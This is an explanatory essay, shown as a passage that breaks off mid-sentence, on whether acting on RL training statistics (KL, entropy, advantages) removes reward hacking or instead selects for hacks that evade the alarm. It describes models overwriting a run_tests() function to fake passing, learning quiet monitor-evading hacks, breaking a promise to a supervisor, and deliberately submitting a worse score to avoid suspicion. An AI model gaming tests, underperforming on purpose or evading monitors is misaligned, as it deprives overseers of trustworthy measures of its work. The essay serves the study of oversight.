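# Whether optimizing against training-dynamics statistics teaches models to hack while looking normal

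## Reward hacking, the statistics of a training run, and four ways to act on them

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers train a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model writes responses to prompts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants, so the model sometimes learns to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers also record statistics about the training process, such as how far the model has moved from its starting point and how varied its output still is. When these statistics look wrong, a developer may stop the run or penalize the model. It is disputed whether this gets rid of reward hacking or merely favours hacks that leave the statistics looking normal.

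### How training makes a response more likely

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and so, by multiplication, to every possible response to a prompt. Seen as a probability distribution over responses, the model goes by the name of policy. Training samples responses from the policy, scores each one, and then changes the model's weights a little. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the subject, reduces the change to a product of two quantities:

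$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\theta$ its weights. The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make $y$ more likely, and $A$ measures how good $y$ was. A positive $A$ makes $y$ more likely and a negative $A$ makes it less likely. The product does not depend on why $y$ scored as it did.

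In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a training environment that gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, programming problems from LeetCode. They gave a reward of 3.0 for code that passed all the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but did not tell it to write that function. If a response defined a function with the same name, the new definition replaced the real one, and the environment ran the model's own tests instead of the developer's. Some responses defined a run_tests() that did nothing. Others checked only the examples printed in the problem, or printed results without comparing them to anything.

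Wong and colleagues count a response as a reward hack when it passes its own version of the tests but fails the real ones. They separately categorize responses that overwrite the tests but also solve the problem, and responses that overwrite the tests so clumsily that they fail even their own version. These responses affect what a developer can achieve by filtering.

The score of 3.0 in this environment is a proxy reward, the number used in training in place of what the developer cares about. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimization that moves probability toward responses with a high proxy reward $\tilde r(x,y)$ while the true objective $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody can observe directly, gets worse. In the coding case, a real solution and a successful hack both earn 3.5, but the hack's advantage is that it works more often.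 Before training, the model solved these problems on only about a fifth of its attempts, whereas an empty test function works on every problem, however hard.

### GRPO and the advantage

This experiment, like much of the work on the subject, uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second large model to predict the reward, then compare each response's reward with the prediction. GRPO compares the rewards of responses with one another instead, so it doesn't need the second model.

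For each prompt, the current policy writes a group of $G$ responses. Wong and colleagues used groups of 16, with 16 prompts per step, and DeepSeekMath used groups of 64. A reward function scores every response, and the method then computes an advantage for each:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the response receives the same advantage, so training reinforces or penalizes the whole response, including parts that had no bearing on the score.

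The update itself contains a safeguard against overly large steps. Write $\rho_i$ for the probability of response $i$ under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. GRPO maximizes the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where clip holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$. Once a good response has become more than $\varepsilon$ likelier, relative to its old probability, pushing it further gains nothing in that update. The original method also subtracts a multiple $\beta$ of the KL divergence, explained below, which ties the policy to an earlier version of itself. Then the policy samples new responses and the cycle repeats, 400 times in the coding experiment.

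Suppose that 16 responses to one prompt contain three real solutions, one successful hack and twelve failures that at least compile. The four successes earn 3.5 each and the failures 0.5 each, so the mean reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 1.30. The hack and the real solutions each get an advantage of +1.73. Rarer successes get larger advantages, so on a harder problem with no real solution, one hack among fifteen failures gets +3.87, the largest value possible in a group of 16. If all 16 responses hack, or all 16 solve the problem honestly, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing further from the group.

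### What developers watch

A training-dynamics statistic is a number computed from the training process, not from reading what the model wrote. The ones discussed here are KL divergence, entropy and advantages. Developers adopted all three to keep training healthy rather than to detect cheating.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, which is a frozen copy of the model, usually the one training started from:

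$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is an average over the trained policy's responses, so it is large when the policy often does things that the reference policy rarely did. Suppose training changed only one thing, so that the policy always produced a kind of response that the reference policy produced once in a thousand tries. The divergence for the whole response would then be $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. GRPO averages the divergence over tokens, so for a 500-token response the same change would be about 0.014 nats per token. A KL figure therefore means little without knowing whether it is per response or per token.

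Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so software estimates the KL divergence from the tokens the model sampled. For each token, *DeepSeekMath* computes the ratio of reference probability to policy probability, subtracts the logarithm of that ratio, and subtracts one. The result is never negative and is correct on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) distinguishes the reference policy from the policy that sampled the group, since the two are easy to confuse. The sampling policy lags only slightly behind the one being updated, while the reference policy stays fixed at the start of training. In the iterative version of GRPO, the developer instead replaces the reference from time to time with the current policy, so KL measures only recent movement.

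Developers watch KL for drift because a policy far from its reference may have lost abilities or fluency that the reward never tested. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook of failed training runs, describes a pattern in which reward climbs steadily, KL to the reference rises without limit, and scores on a separate evaluation fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma attributes this pattern to a policy that gains reward by exploiting the reward function. So practitioners already read KL as a sign of hacking, though Verma relies on the separate evaluation to confirm it. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models now omit the KL penalty, but they can still compute KL and watch it.

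Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. At each position in a response, with $s_t$ standing for the prompt and the text so far,

$$H_t = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats. If one of them has a probability of 99%, the figure drops to 0.06. The policy entropy that appears on a dashboard is the average of $H_t$ over the tokens of many responses, as *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines it. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer.)

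The usual worry is entropy collapse, in which entropy falls rapidly and the model then writes nearly the same thing every time. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), a model that no longer varies its responses stops finding better ones. Too much entropy is also a problem, since, according to *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), noise then swamps the gradient and learning becomes unstable. But low entropy does not by itself mean that something has gone wrong. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the relation between entropy and performance varies by task, and traced collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantage. So entropy tends to fall because training is reinforcing whatever scored well, whether that was a good proof or an empty test function.

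Finally, advantages indicate whether there is anything to learn from and whether updates are likely to be steady. Their mean is close to zero by construction, so it is useful only for checking the code, but their spread is more informative. Manning's *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, a chapter of a textbook on building reasoning models, treats a spread near zero as the point where learning has stopped, and suggests ending a run early when every response earns full reward. However, dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages in every group a spread of exactly one, unless all the rewards in the group are equal, in which case the spread is zero. Over a whole batch, the spread therefore mostly reflects how many groups have all their rewards equal. It does not show whether those rewards are equal because the model solved the problem or because it hacked it. Equal rewards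 can also make training unstable, because a KL term, if the loss has one, is then the only thing still changing the weights. The Manning chapter links some collapses to this.

### Penalty, screening, stop signal, discarded run

When one of these statistics crosses a threshold, stopping the run affects the model through a different mechanism than lowering its reward does. Verma suggests either strengthening the KL penalty or stopping earlier when KL grows too large, as if the two were interchangeable. Wang and colleagues also group them together, arguing that metrics used as early-stopping signals or as terms in the loss come under continuous optimization pressure and lose their value as measures.

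A penalty changes the score. In its simplest form, the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any response that sets off the alarm. The standard penalty in the coding experiment was 3.0, equal to the reward for passing the tests. With this method, training can only favour responses that avoid the alarm if the policy happens to sample them. The developer can instead add a term to the loss, as GRPO does with KL, so that the gradient runs directly through the statistic and includes the direction that lowers it. Either way, training now favours a response that does not set off the alarm over an equally good one that does.

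Screening removes flagged responses without changing the rewards of the others. Wong and colleagues remove a flagged response before computing the group's mean and standard deviation and set its contribution to the policy update to zero, although the KL term still applies to its tokens. Heavy screening leaves fewer responses to learn from and more groups in which all the rewards are equal.

For the group of 16 described earlier, and a detector that flags the single hack, the advantages come out as follows.

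| | Three real solutions | Twelve failures | The hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Penalty of 3.0 | +2.08 | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Screening | +2.00 | −0.50 | none |

The penalty makes the hack less likely, while screening only removes the reinforcement it would have received. Suppose one of the three "real solutions" is a second hack that the detector missed. It still earns 3.5, so its advantage is +2.08 under the penalty and +2.00 under screening, compared with +1.73 without intervention. Both methods reinforce the undetected hack more strongly because they lower the average reward it is compared with. Screening can also fail when the detector is perfect. Wong and colleagues used the real tests to screen out every true hack, but hacking still emerged in four of ten runs, because responses that overwrote the tests without meeting the strict definition of a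 hack stayed in the update and sustained the behavior.

A stop signal acts on checkpoints, the saved copies of the model. When the alarm goes off, the developer ends the run or returns to a checkpoint from before the trouble. The alarm doesn't affect the rewards or gradients, so the developer keeps a model that the unaltered training process had already produced.

In the last case, the developer discards the run and starts another, perhaps changing only the random seed. This can help only if runs turn out differently, and they do. On an easier set of coding problems in the same study, 60% of the unmonitored runs ended in hacking and the rest did not, although they differed only in their seed. Here again, the developer uses the alarm to choose which model to keep, not to train any model.

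Only a penalty changes which responses earn reward. Screening removes responses, a stop signal removes checkpoints, and discarding removes whole runs. All four exert selection pressure, meaning they make some behaviours more likely to survive than others, but they act on different objects and differ greatly in how many chances they offer to select. Each coding run produced 256 responses per step for 400 steps, or about 100,000 responses, while a developer who restarts a run might do so a handful of times.

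Statistics also differ from monitors in how easily developers can apply them to individual responses. A monitor flags individual responses by reading their text or the model's internal activations, so its output can be used directly in a penalty or a screen. KL and entropy are measured over a whole batch. To use either in a penalty or a screen, the developer must add it to the loss or compute a version for each response, such as the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. The batch figure is enough for stopping or discarding a run.

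### Three outcomes behind one quiet dashboard

When a developer acts in one of these four ways on an alarm computed from KL, entropy or advantages, does the model they finally keep hack less than it would have after the same training without the alarm? Or does it hack about as much, in ways that leave the statistic within its normal range?

Normal-looking training curves cannot answer this question, because they are compatible with three situations. In the first, hacking is gone, and the policy solves the problems it can and fails the others. In the second, the model is hacking but the statistic does not register it. Wang and colleagues give a reason to expect this from KL, which adds up all departures from the reference policy regardless of their meaning. A small change, such as a flattering tone, can therefore raise the reward while barely moving the total. The statistic is no help in this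 situation, but the model would have hacked in the same way if nobody had computed it.

In the remaining situation, the alarm is part of the reason training produced a quiet hack, one that does not disturb the statistic. Without the alarm, the hack would have disturbed it. Only this situation is learned concealment, and it need not involve any intention to deceive. Quiet hacks only have to receive more reward than loud ones for training to reinforce them. Wong and colleagues use the term monitor evasion for the equivalent with monitors, where the model learns to respond in ways that specifically lower the monitor's accuracy. Discarding runs can also leave a model whose hacks are all quiet, which looks very similar from outside, even though no model learned anything from the alarm.

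Telling these situations apart requires two things that a dashboard lacks. The first is a measure of hacking that does not depend on the statistic, such as the real tests that Wong and colleagues kept running behind the overwritten ones. This measure shows whether the model has stopped hacking. The second is a set of comparison runs with the alarm switched off, which show whether the surviving hacks would have taken the same form anyway. Some experiments with text and activation monitors have both. There is little such evidence for KL, entropy and advantages, and much of the argument about them relies on results from monitors.

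## The view that any alarm used in training becomes something to avoid

People who are most pessimistic about these alarms expect that, with enough training, acting on one will produce a model that hacks without setting it off. Their argument starts from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

The law already accounts for ordinary reward hacking. Wang and colleagues argue that a high proxy reward usually goes with good work early in training. Strong optimization then pushes the policy toward kinds of response that were rare when the developer built the reward, and there a high score no longer implies quality. The same reasoning applies to a statistic that the developer watches. If large KL divergence gives some warning of hacking, it does so because the two tended to occur together in runs where nobody acted on KL. Once developers act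 on it, hacking with a large KL disappears but hacking with a small KL survives, so a small KL becomes weak evidence that a model is honest. This is why Wang and colleagues put early-stopping signals in the same class as loss terms. They also recommend measures that are mathematically hard for a policy to bypass, so they accept that some measures should hold up better than others.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz turned this worry into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. A model produces an output X by some method M, such as a chain of written reasoning, and a developer examines M with an inspection technique T. Mowshowitz wants developers to train only on X, partly because T is how they detect misbehaviour, so training on T removes their means of checking whether the training worked. He had in mind techniques for reading a model's thinking. KL and entropy don't reveal a model's thinking,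 but a developer who relies on them to catch hacking is using them as T.

Mowshowitz also quotes an older form of the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk: optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Someone can therefore hold this view and still expect a penalty to do some good. Mowshowitz expects a little pressure to teach the model to give up the hacks that get caught, and a lot more pressure to teach it to fool the monitor, which earns more reward but is harder for the model to discover. The main experimental support comes from OpenAI researchers, who found that penalizing a model for what it wrote in its monitored reasoning can hide its intent without ending the hacking.

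The rule also covers indirect uses of T. Mowshowitz reproduces a short dialogue by the researcher Davidad, in which Frog shields a model's reasoning from the gradient and Toad replies that selection pressure remains. OpenAI's researchers had a similar but milder concern. If developers fix only the training-environment flaws that a monitor helped them find, they may steer the model toward hacks the monitor misses, though the researchers had found no evidence of this. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what models pursue, lists inferences from training dynamics among the signals developers might withhold from training and use to judge a model. It also warns that developers who keep adjusting their training until a model passes may get one that has learned to behave well in evaluations. Read strictly, Mowshowitz's rule would cover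 even choosing a checkpoint by its KL, although it is disputed whether choosing a model has much in common with training one.

### How quiet hacks can spread without intent

The mechanism behind this view requires only three things: several behaviours that earn the same reward, an alarm that lowers the reward for some of them, and an update that responds to reward. Examples of the first are easy to find. Wang and colleagues describe a reward as compressing everything the developer cares about into one number, so very different responses end up with the same score. In the coding experiment by Wong and colleagues, an empty test function and one that printed results without comparing them could both earn full marks.

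Suppose a policy solves a problem honestly in 20% of its attempts, hacks loudly (setting off the alarm) in 16%, hacks quietly in 4%, and fails in 60%. Suppose it solves a harder problem honestly in only 1% of its attempts, but hacks at the same rates. Each update multiplies the probability of a response by a factor that depends only on the response's advantage, and a penalty makes a loud hack worth no more than a failure. After long training, the policy's responses divide as follows.

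| | Honest solutions | Loud hacks | Quiet hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problem, no penalty | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Ordinary problem, penalty | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Hard problem, no penalty | 5% | 76% | 19% |
| Hard problem, penalty | 20% | 0% | 80% |

The penalty works well on the ordinary problem, cutting hacking from 50% to 17%. On the hard problem it cuts hacking only from 95% to 80%, and the alarm is silent throughout. The penalty doesn't change the reward for honest solutions or quiet hacks, so the ratio between them stays where it started, at five to one on the ordinary problem and one to four on the hard one. The result therefore depends on what share of the successes that don't trigger the alarm were honest before training. False alarms make the result worse. If the penalty also hit half of the honest solutions to the ordinary problem, quiet hacks would end up at 29%.

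Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a general form of this result. Let $s(x,y)$ be a score for some trait of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Here it could be 1 for a quiet hack and 0 for anything else. Let $T_t$ be the average of $s$ over the responses that the policy gives at step $t$, and let $\omega_t(x,y)$ be the probability of the response after the update divided by its probability before. The new average is the old policy's average of $\omega_t s$, since multiplying by $\omega_t$ turns old probabilities into new ones. The average of $\omega_t$ itself is 1, because probabilities must still add up to 1. Subtracting the old average from the new one therefore leaves a covariance:

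$$T_{t+1} - T_t \;=\; \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t\, s] - \mathbb{E}_t[s] \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega_t,\, s)$$

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. A trait becomes more common exactly when training, on average, makes the responses that have it more likely. The reward doesn't have to measure the trait, and the formula has no term for what the model knows or wants. On the ordinary problem above, the penalty on loud hacks raises the advantage of a quiet hack from +1.22 to +1.78 in a large group, so the share of quiet hacks grows about 45% faster at the first update.

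Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. They gave every response a hidden quality, which determined its reward, and a yes-or-no trait that correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation reproduced both curves. They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the share of training questions with a correct suggestion ranged from 10% to 90% across runs. The reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The trait was how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model. Over 100 updates, the sum of the changes that the equation predicted from sampled responses was close to the change they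 measured directly.

These experiments had no alarm and no hacking. They show that one can estimate the covariance in a real training run. The equation itself is algebra, so it holds for any trait of a response, including whether it sets off an alarm. It also holds for a population of whole runs. If the developer keeps some runs and discards others, the same covariance gives the change in the average amount of quiet hacking among the runs that remain, though a handful of runs provides little variation to select from.

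Selection acts only on responses that occur, so in the toy experiment a trait that no response had could not spread, however much reward it would have earned. *The behavioral selection model* makes the same point about language models, many of which probably finish training without some high-reward hacks because they never tried them. It adds that a model penalized a few times early on may drop a hack for good, and so never try the subtler version that would have earned more reward. This helps the developer, but the table leaves it out because it treats each kind of response as separate. In a neural network, making one response less likely also changes the probability of similar ones, so a penalty on loud hacks might suppress quiet ones too. But a quiet hack that training reinforced on hard problems might also spread to easy ones.

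### If the model reasons about its grader

A model that thought about how the developer would judge its work could work out which hack would go undetected and try that one first, rather than finding it by chance.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Monitors count as graders, as do reward models and evaluations. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that wants to please the grader and a model that wants to do what the developer intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed by fine-tuning two copies of it on different sets of invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. In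 one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. A consistent difference in how the copies behave then shows which authority has more influence on the model.

The models were checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish the task without it. An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. On 14 coding evaluations, where the conflict was over style, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader's influence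 also tended to grow, though by different amounts in different evaluations. Comparatively little changed when the documents set users against the developer, with no grader involved.

Training on hacks seems to strengthen a model's tendency to adapt its code to what it believes about the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. Højmark and colleagues found that beliefs about the grader shifted this version's coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. A version of another open model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less after similar training.

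If a model of this kind were penalized whenever an alarm fired, its good behaviour afterwards would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues point out that a policy which correctly predicts the grader gets as much reward as an honest one, so training can't favor the honest one. The penalty might only correct the model's beliefs about what the grader checks. They also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model, in which a model obtained the correct answers without authorization and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model adjusted its score on a task to avoid attention, which is different from adjusting a statistic of its training.

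Whether a model has a reason to avoid an alarm also depends on its motive. A model that cares only about reward has no reason to avoid an alarm that only ends the run, since the alarm takes no reward away. *The behavioral selection model* contrasts such models with influence-seekers, which act to keep their influence over the model that the developer finally deploys. An influence-seeker that knew about a stop signal would have a reason to avoid it.

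Researchers have begun to work out when training should produce models that think about reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a formal way to measure the pressures that make traits more common in reinforcement learning, and tests it on real training runs. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical toy model in which training on a more diverse set of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even when it starts out very rare. If real training behaves like the toy model, adding many different alarms to many different environments could favour a general habit of finding out what each grader checks over narrow tricks that each get past one alarm in one environment.

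The evidence for reward-seeking is still limited. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it makes generalizing from that result less safe. A model can also hack without reasoning about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study by Højmark and colleagues, gives the example of a model that has simply learned to skip difficult tests. The study also instilled beliefs only about coding style and honesty. Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment with beliefs about KL or entropy, which would show whether a model can use the knowledge that its developer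 monitors these statistics.

### What happened to detectors elsewhere

Pessimists can cite past results from anomaly detection, the study of how to spot inputs that don't belong. Researchers in that field have often reported good results for a detector on a fixed collection of anomalies, but those results did not last once someone produced anomalies with the detector in mind. The field therefore now asks for adaptive evaluation, in which the tester assumes that whoever makes the anomalies knows how the detector works and adjusts to it.

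The best-studied case involves images that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting such images is not much easier than labelling them correctly. Suppose a detector either rejects or correctly labels any image altered by up to $\varepsilon$. It can then be turned into a classifier that correctly labels any image altered by up to $\varepsilon/2$. When the detector rejects an image, the classifier searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that label. The search always succeeds because the unaltered original lies within that distance. Any image it finds is at most $\varepsilon$ from the original, so the detector's guarantee covers it. The search would be far too slow in practice, but a shortage of data, rather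 than computing power, seems to hold back robust classifiers, and the construction needs no extra data.

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims about 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results, if true, would have implied classifiers far more robust than any that researchers knew how to build, yet none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. When other researchers re-evaluated the detectors, many failed completely. Careful design helps, but only partly. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a more recent detector built to withstand adaptation, which its designers tested adaptively. On a standard set of images, it scored 97.7 for ordinary anomalies and 67.1 for adapted ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On a harder set, the score fell from 76.3 to 55.4.

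Theorists have also asked when a detector can work if it learns only from normal examples. A developer who sets a KL threshold from past healthy runs is in a similar position, knowing what normal training looks like but not what future hacks will look like. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proved several impossibility theorems for this problem and gave conditions under which they do not apply. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that no learning method can guarantee success in general, even when normal and abnormal inputs never overlap, but that a guarantee is possible if some minimum distance always separates them. Selection against conspicuous hacks undermines that condition because it first removes the hacks that look least like normal training, leaving those closest to it.

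Detectors can fail even when nobody sets out to defeat them. If they couldn't, the evidence above would tell us little about training. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the AI alignment theory group ARC, gives an example. Fermat's test for whether a number $n$ is prime is to pick a smaller number $a$ and check whether $a^n$ leaves the remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Primes always pass. Almost all other numbers fail for some choice of $a$, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. The test is nearly perfect on random numbers. But someone who uses it to search for a prime with an additional property, one that is rare among primes and common among other numbers, may get a Carmichael number instead, because the search keeps whatever passes.

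The hard problem in the earlier table has the same structure, with honest solutions corresponding to the rare primes. For primes, a developer could replace the bad test because better ones exist. ARC hopes that it is similarly always possible to distinguish good results that an AI system reached in the intended way from those it reached by tampering with the measurements. The essay puts the chance of a general theorem strong enough for that purpose at about 20%.

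### Where training differs from an attack

An attacker in an adaptive evaluation aims only to get past the defense and works on each input until it does. Training raises the probability of whatever scores well, including honest solutions, so on problems the model can solve, much of the pressure from a penalty goes into solving them. This difference weakens the inference a good deal and explains why the ordinary problem in the table comes out so well. It matters less when the statistic is a term in the loss, because training then has the gradient through the statistic, the kind of access that makes adaptive attacks so effective. Training can also change a policy as much as the reward and the KL term allow, whereas an image attacker must keep each alteration small.

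A batch average fits the analogy even less well. In Wong and colleagues' setup, each step had 256 responses, so each response contributed less than half a percent of the average. If a developer responds to a high average by subtracting the same amount from every reward in the batch, the penalty cancels when GRPO subtracts each group's mean, and every advantage stays the same. A batch alarm used this way can't teach the model anything, including concealment; only a per-response version or a loss term can. However, the averaging also makes the alarm a poor detector, since a modest amount of hacking can be lost in the ordinary variation between batches. A developer who finds hacks that don't raise the average should first suspect that they never did, rather than that training taught the model to hide them.

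Unlike text, KL and entropy also have no wording to disguise. A model can describe a plan in innocent language and still carry it out, but it can lower its KL only by writing responses that the reference policy would have been more likely to write, which is a real change in behaviour. *The behavioral selection model* similarly argues that a model cannot cleverly fake measurements of its internal computations, because it has no deliberate control over how these look at a low level, although ordinary overfitting may still produce misleading readings. The same should hold for KL, because a model does not normally see the probabilities that the reference policy assigns to its responses.

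Reinforcing a hack also makes it easier to detect with KL. As training makes a response more likely, the log of its probability under the policy relative to its probability under the reference rises, even if its text still looks innocent. If the policy becomes ten times as likely to produce a particular hack, that hack's log-ratio rises by 2.3 nats. A hack can therefore take over a policy without raising KL much only if the reference policy already produced it fairly often.

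On the other hand, KL and entropy respond to any change in behaviour, so honest learning can also set off the alarm. If the honest solution requires a bigger departure from the reference policy than the hack does, a KL penalty favours the hack. Designers of anomaly detectors chose features that distinguished the anomalies they knew about, but KL and entropy were not selected this way, so a hack may need little or no adaptation to avoid the alarm.

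## The view that stopping a run is unlike penalizing the model

Some people accept the pessimists' case against penalties but not against stopping, because stopping or discarding a run leaves every reward unchanged. Wang and colleagues put early-stopping signals in the same class as loss terms, but they also list them among the remedies, as a way to halt training before over-optimization ruins the model. The main argument for the distinction comes from a calculation about tests for misaligned models in general, not from data on KL or entropy.

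### One test, two uses

The AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott made the argument in March 2025, and *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay on whether to use misbehaviour detectors in training, draws on it. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) Suppose a developer has a list of training ideas, only 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what the developer intends. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to get around, because for every misaligned model that fails, there is another with almost the same weights that is also misaligned but passes.

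In the first use, the developer adds a penalty to the loss for failing the test. Training can then remove the penalty either by making the model aligned or by changing it into a nearby misaligned model that passes. MacDermott expects training to make the second change because it is smaller, so nearly every model would pass but still only 10% would be aligned. MacDermott acknowledges that this is a guess about how gradient descent behaves.

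In the second use, the developer trains without the penalty, applies the test at the end, discards any model that fails and tries another idea. Of 100 ideas, 10 give aligned models, of which 9 pass, and 90 give misaligned models, of which 9 also pass. Half of the 18 passing models are aligned, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. This follows from Bayes' rule, without any assumption about gradient descent. It takes more computing time, because only 18% of runs pass and the developer needs about 5.6 runs on average to get one that does.

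MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to manage it probably does speak French. The other puts up a poster offering the money to anyone who can translate the same sentence. Unlike the strangers, people who see the poster have a reason to prepare, so the first passer-by looks up the answer.

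How well discarding works depends on how accurate the test is and how often the ideas produce aligned models. If 1% of ideas produce aligned models, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott accepts this, and suggests that several decent tests could together be as good as one excellent test if their errors were independent. With two independent tests as accurate as the original, 90% of the models that passed both would be aligned, though only 9% of runs would pass both. KL and entropy would make a poor pair because both come from the same token probabilities, and a policy that settles on one kind of response usually changes both at once.

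For reward hacking, the "ideas" may be no more than different random seeds. On the easier coding problems of Wong and colleagues, 40% of unmonitored runs did not end in hacking. If an alarm correctly classified 90% of each kind of run, discarding the runs it flagged would raise that share to 86%, and 2.4 runs would have to be started for each one kept. However, no statistic is known to be that accurate, and if every run in an environment ends in hacking, discarding runs cannot produce a clean one.

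### Replies to the argument

The calculation assumes that runs are independent, which is unrealistic. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that training runs often differ only in a few settings, and that even very different ideas come from the same community of researchers. If one idea fails because the problem is hard, the others are likely to fail too. Each failed run should therefore lower the developer's estimate of the chance that the remaining ideas will work.

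The effect can be large. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the problem is tractable, in which case 40% of ideas work, and a 75% chance that no ideas work. A randomly chosen idea then has a 10% chance of working, and a model that passes on the first run has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first four runs fail and the fifth passes, that chance is only 17%, because the failures make it more likely that the problem is intractable and that the fifth model passed by luck. A developer who keeps going until something passes ends up with an aligned model 21% of the time, about twice the original 10% but well below the 50% for a first-run pass.

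Developers also choose each new attempt based on what went wrong, rather than drawing ideas at random, as MacDermott concedes. The reply to MacDermott argues that this is a better use of a good test than blind resampling, because failed runs show which ideas to drop. In the coding environment, a developer who traced an alarm to responses that redefined run_tests() could make that function impossible to overwrite, which would protect every later run from the same hack. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* similarly holds that the odds on a retry depend on how much the developer learned from the failure and how far back the run restarts. But a developer who doesn't find the cause may change settings until the alarm stops, even if the hack remains.

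A more basic objection in the reply to MacDermott is that every training objective already includes the test to some degree. Almost everything developers reward has some correlation with alignment, so an ordinary objective already mixes proxies for it. KL is an unusually clear case. If a developer keeps GRPO's KL penalty and also stops runs when KL gets too high, the decision to stop depends on a quantity that training was already pushing down.

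To compare ways of training, the reply writes Bayes' rule with the training method $m$ made explicit. Let $A$ mean that the model is aligned and $T$ that it passes the test:

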